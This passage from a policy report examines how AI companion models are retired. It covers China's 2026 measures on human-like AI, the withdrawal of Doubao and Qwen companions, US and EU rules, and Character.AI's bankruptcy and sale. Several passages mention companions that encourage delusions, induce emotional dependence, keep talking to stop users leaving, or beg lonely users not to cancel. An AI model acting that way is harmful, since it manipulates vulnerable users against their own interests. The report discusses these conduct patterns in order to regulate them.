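If the safety tests had shown that Alder encouraged delusions in long conversations, six months would be too long to keep it in the app. The developer would close Alder to new users and minors the same day, move risky conversations to a safer model with a visible label, and shut Alder down in the app within two weeks. A business that uses Alder to sort invoices could still have six months, but a companion app that uses it through the API could not, because its users would face the same danger.

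The developer can also use the retirement to test whether its farewell guide works. It could offer the guide to a random half of the users who agree to take part in a study, give everyone the same crisis support, and ask both halves about their sleep, mood and friendships one month and six months later. If the guide makes no difference, or makes people feel worse, the developer can drop it before retiring the next model. The length of notice would be harder to test, because news of the date would spread within hours.

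## What do laws require when people depend on an AI companion?

Few laws would require a developer to retire a model as carefully as in the Alder example. China has the broadest rules on AI companions, covering both emotional dependence and the end of a service. California and New York mainly require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to respond when users mention suicide. The European Union has no law specific to AI companions, but its consumer and data protection rules give people some rights when a product changes.

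### What China's measures require

Five Chinese government departments published interim measures on human-like AI interaction on April 10, 2026, which took effect on July 15. The measures apply to services offered to the public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants, customer service and educational tools are exempt unless they also do this.

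シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates all 32 articles of China's interim measures on anthropomorphic AI services into Japanese. Article 8 forbids providers to pander excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage users' real relationships. The Chinese wording, which 郭 (2026) reproduces almost exactly in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, puts all of this in a single item, so it can mean that a provider breaks the rule only when the dependence it induces damages someone's relationships. The Japanese translation reads this way. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) puts "or" between dependence and harm to relationships, which makes the ban much wider. On either reading, the rule restricts providers and doesn't forbid adults to love a chatbot.

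Article 10 also bars providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. Under Article 18, a provider that notices signs of excessive dependence must remind the user that the replies come from AI. The article also requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the time reminder as one for dependent users, but in the full translation it applies to everyone. Article 19 forbids a companion to keep talking to stop someone from leaving.

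The rules for minors are stricter. Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other human-like service. Parents must be able to block particular characters and limit spending. When a user of any age shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, providers must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

Three articles are relevant when a companion changes or disappears. Article 20 requires providers to tell users before stopping a service or, if they can't, to announce it promptly, but it sets no minimum notice period. Article 16 gives users the option to copy or delete their chat history. Article 22 requires a safety assessment when a service launches, when new technology significantly changes it, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

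A provider that refuses to correct a violation can be ordered to stop the service and fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health.

*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), an article in Sun Yat-sen University's social science journal, argues that the measures use too narrow a standard to identify vulnerable people, and proposes taking their mental state into account. The special protections go to minors and the elderly, but an isolated 30-year-old may be at greater risk than a sociable pensioner. To identify that 30-year-old, however, a provider has to monitor private conversations closely. In *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), an interview published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, the centre's deputy secretary-general, Xin Yanyan, says that the balance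 between protecting users and respecting their autonomy still has to be worked out in practice.

### How Chinese platforms withdrew their companions

Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot app, had 382 million monthly users in June 2026. Like Alibaba's Qwen, it let people create "agents", either task assistants or companions with a name, a personality and a voice. On July 3, ByteDance told Doubao users that agents would go offline on July 15. Alibaba notified Qwen users the next day. Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?* that Qwen would disable human-like and user-made agents on July 10 and everything else on July 15, so people with a companion on Qwen had six days' notice. Tencent had already removed companions from its Yuanbao chatbot on June 30, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*.

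Doubao let people view and save their conversations until October 15, when it would delete the conversations. It also invited users to move their characters to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app. 王 (2026) reports in *豆包、千问均下线智能体功能* that Qwen users could export conversations and look up their agents' settings in an updated version of the app. They lost access to both after July 15, the day the measures gave users the option to copy their chats. Both companies also suggested taking screenshots, according to 金融界's *千问豆包7月15日暂停AI Agent服务* (2026).

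凤凰网's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026) describes a platform with no bulk export, where users who wanted to transfer their chats to a separate app had to select messages by hand. One student, Xiaojing, had talked to a game character for 673 days but couldn't transfer any of the chats because another user had created the character. She rebuilt the character by hand on another service, but its replies were incoherent. Three days before the shutdown, Xue Hanlin, a graduate student at Peking University, published a free export tool, and more than 200 people saved the instructions.

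Some users said goodbye quietly, while others posted bad reviews of the replacement app, refused to transfer their data and filed nearly 1,000 complaints on consumer sites. Many of the campaigners insisted that they weren't emotionally dependent and were defending their "digital intellectual property". 凤凰网 attributes this partly to a wish for wider support and partly to shame. Denying dependence also made tactical sense, because admitting it would have meant describing the harm that the new rules were meant to prevent. The complaints therefore probably understate how attached people were.

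In interviews, users described both help and harm from the companions they lost. Li, a 24-year-old student who had talked to her Doubao companion for more than five hours a day, told Sixth Tone that it had pulled her out of "the spiral of self-doubt". Another woman had exchanged over 35,000 messages with an agent modelled on her ex-boyfriend, which had made her cling to the past. She grieved when it disappeared, tried Maoxiang and then paid for a copy elsewhere, but it never felt the same.

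### Did the rules require this?

The measures didn't require companies to withdraw companions from adults. They encourage companionship services for the elderly, and ByteDance sent Doubao's users to another companion app. People leaving Doubao and Qwen also moved to other chatbot services, which began asking for identification.

Still, the rules clearly influenced the decision. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 宋 and 温 that the main reasons were the cost of compliance and uncertainty about the risks (*AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*, 2026). Nobody knows exactly when a conversation becomes "continuing emotional interaction", so a company may find it safer to remove the whole feature. Doubao had over 8 million agents in May 2024, and checking that many user-made characters would be expensive. The largest fine is trivial for ByteDance, so the cost of checking and the risk of an order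 to suspend the service probably mattered more.

Doubao gave only "product function adjustments" as its reason for shutting down personalized AI agents. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes the internet commentator Liu Dingding, who suggested that the companies also wanted to spend less on features that made little money. Neither company has published enough to show how much each motive mattered.

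Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a state institute, told 科技日报 (*AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线*, 2026) that the measures set safety limits without holding back custom agents. That describes the text fairly, but a regulator also has to consider how companies will respond to a vague rule. It is harder to blame the regulator for the short notice, because the companies had known the date since April 10 and told users less than two weeks before it.

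The rules did require apps to withdraw romantic characters from minors. *告别“赛博恋人”？* (程, 2026) reports 344 complaints about agents on a consumer site by July 15, some of them about other apps. One came from a self-described minor who had paid for a companion that the app then restricted. The app was right to restrict romantic characters for this user, but the user also complained of getting no notice and being unable to reach customer service, neither of which helps protect a child.

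### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 243 has applied since January 1, 2026 to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. They must also maintain and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referral to crisis services. For users they know are minors, they must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable steps against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

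An earlier draft of the bill would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back. Legislators removed this requirement, so the final law barely addresses dependence in adults.

New York's law, which took effect on November 5, 2025, requires AI companions to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. Companions must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (though this needn't be repeated more than once a day) and at least every three hours as it continues. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so two days of violations could cost as much as the largest Chinese fine.

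Many attached users already know that their companion is software, so these reminders give them no new information. The people who mourned Soulmate knew this, and being reminded every three hours wouldn't have made the loss easier. The crisis procedures are more useful because they apply whatever the user believes about the companion. Neither state's law requires notice, an export or a farewell when a companion disappears.

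The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation. A companion that begs a lonely user not to cancel a subscription might break these rules, but someone would have to show that it was likely to cause significant harm. Under the Act, providers must tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

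Under the Digital Content Directive of 2019, a company that alters a digital service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed must have a valid reason stated in the contract and must tell customers clearly. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse for a customer, the customer can cancel without charge within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the unaltered version at no extra cost. This exception gives companies some reason to keep an old model available for a while, but otherwise the customer's remedy is to leave. Leaving helps someone who is paying for a tool that no longer works, but the user who thought Rui couldn't exist without GPT-4o would get at most a refund.

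European data protection law, which Italy used against Replika, gives people a right to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided. This right should cover a user's own messages, but it is less clear that it covers the companion's replies.

| | Limits on dependence | Disclosure and crisis help | Protection when a service changes or ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Bans inducing harmful dependence; requires warnings | Both | Notice of an ending, copies of chats, safety assessment of major changes |
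| California | Break reminders for known minors | Both | None specific to companions |
| New York | None beyond regular reminders | Both | None specific to companions |
| European Union | Bans harmful manipulation | Disclosure only | Notice of changes, a right to cancel, a copy of personal data |

US federal law has few rules specific to companions, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed a companion law by December 2026. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor companions, but such an inquiry creates no new duties. Among other state laws, Utah's 2025 act on mental health chatbots limits companies' sale of what users type. It covers chatbots that offer something like therapy, so it may not apply to many companies.

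### Character.AI's ban, bankruptcy and sale

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25, though they could still make stories and videos with its characters. No American companion law required the ban, but the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide was suing the company, and regulators were paying attention. California's law, which had not yet taken effect, allows minors to use companions. The ban was stricter in one respect than China's later measures, which let teenagers talk to characters that aren't partners or relatives.

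Character.AI declared bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Its assets included a vast store of conversations that users had believed were only between them and a character. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that the states objected to selling these conversations.

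In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's statement, promises that the service will keep running and that user data will transfer to the buyer. The transfer will exclude accounts and data belonging to under-18s.

Such a sale may be the best available outcome for an attached adult, because a buyer that takes over the models, character descriptions and conversations can keep the persona going. But the buyer can also replace the model or raise the price, and it will hold confessions that the user made to a different company. Excluding minors' data from the sale protects them from these risks, but they may lose the only record of a relationship that mattered to them unless they can save their chats first.

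American bankruptcy law protects users' privacy mainly by holding a company to its own privacy policy. If the policy in force at the time of bankruptcy bars the transfer of personal information, a sale that departs from it needs a review by a consumer privacy ombudsman and the court's approval. If the policy allows data to pass to a buyer, as many do, this protection is much weaker. The law doesn't treat a companion as its user's property, so the seller doesn't have to offer the character to the user before selling it.

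If there is no buyer, the servers eventually shut down. Customers can claim money in the bankruptcy, but they compete with other creditors and can't compel a company with no staff to run a model. Some may be able to rebuild a companion from saved files, as Soulmate's users did. Customers therefore need to be able to use any right to those files before the company fails.

### Should the law require notice, export and assessment?

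A duty to give users notice would be the simplest of these to add. China already has one, but a company could comply by telling users the day before. A law could require at least, for example, 60 days' notice before a company ends a service or removes a model that people choose by name.

Companies would reasonably object to waiting 60 days to act on a dangerous model. The law could let them act at once if they publish their reasons, although some would then call a commercial decision a safety measure. A company that has run out of money also can't keep its servers running. Regulators could require companion app companies to set aside enough money to pay for a final month, but this would be hardest on small firms. The duty to give notice should also exclude routine updates, because people would learn to ignore constant notices. Some notices might even create a sense of loss, as suggested by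 the experiment in which an offer to restore an unchanged companion slightly increased mourning.

A right to export would have helped Xiaojing, who had a companion's conversations but no practical way to move them elsewhere. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who researches AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should let users save memories and move characters, and give them ways to mourn. To be useful, an export would have to include the whole history in one file, with the companion's replies and any settings the user wrote.

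Xiaojing's case also shows the main difficulty, which is that other people may have an interest in what is exported. Someone else had designed the character, and a game company had created the original. Letting her keep her own conversations harms neither of them, but exporting the character's hidden instructions might. The woman who recreated her ex-boyfriend had uploaded recordings of his voice, and he has an interest in where they go. A complete archive of someone's private life is also useful to a thief or an abusive partner. These are good reasons to check a user's identity before an export and to leave out some material, but not to make people copy messages one at a time.

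A duty to assess the effects of a change is the hardest to design. China's measures require an assessment after a major technical change, and Article 23 lists what it must cover, including crisis response, time spent and complaints. The list does not include the effects on people who lose a companion. A broader duty could require the company to estimate how many users a change would affect, plan support for them and check afterwards whether the plan worked.

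The result of an assessment would depend heavily on what the company compared the change with. Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing people's lives with two alternatives, having no companion and having a more responsibly designed one. By that standard, the assessment would have to cover more than the grief in the first fortnight. But a company can't observe either alternative directly, and it has an interest in reporting that its change did no harm. An outside reviewer could check the method, at further cost.

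Having to study the distress caused by every new safeguard could also lead companies to postpone the ones users will hate. A better rule would let companies introduce urgent safeguards first and assess the effects afterwards.

Doubao and Qwen show a further risk, which is that a large company can escape costly or unclear duties by removing its companion. Users then suffer the loss that the duties were supposed to soften. A law could reduce this risk by requiring every companion service to provide notice and export, and requiring full assessments only above a threshold such as China's 100,000 monthly users. The duties that apply when a service ends would also have to cover companies leaving the market, since users need them most then.
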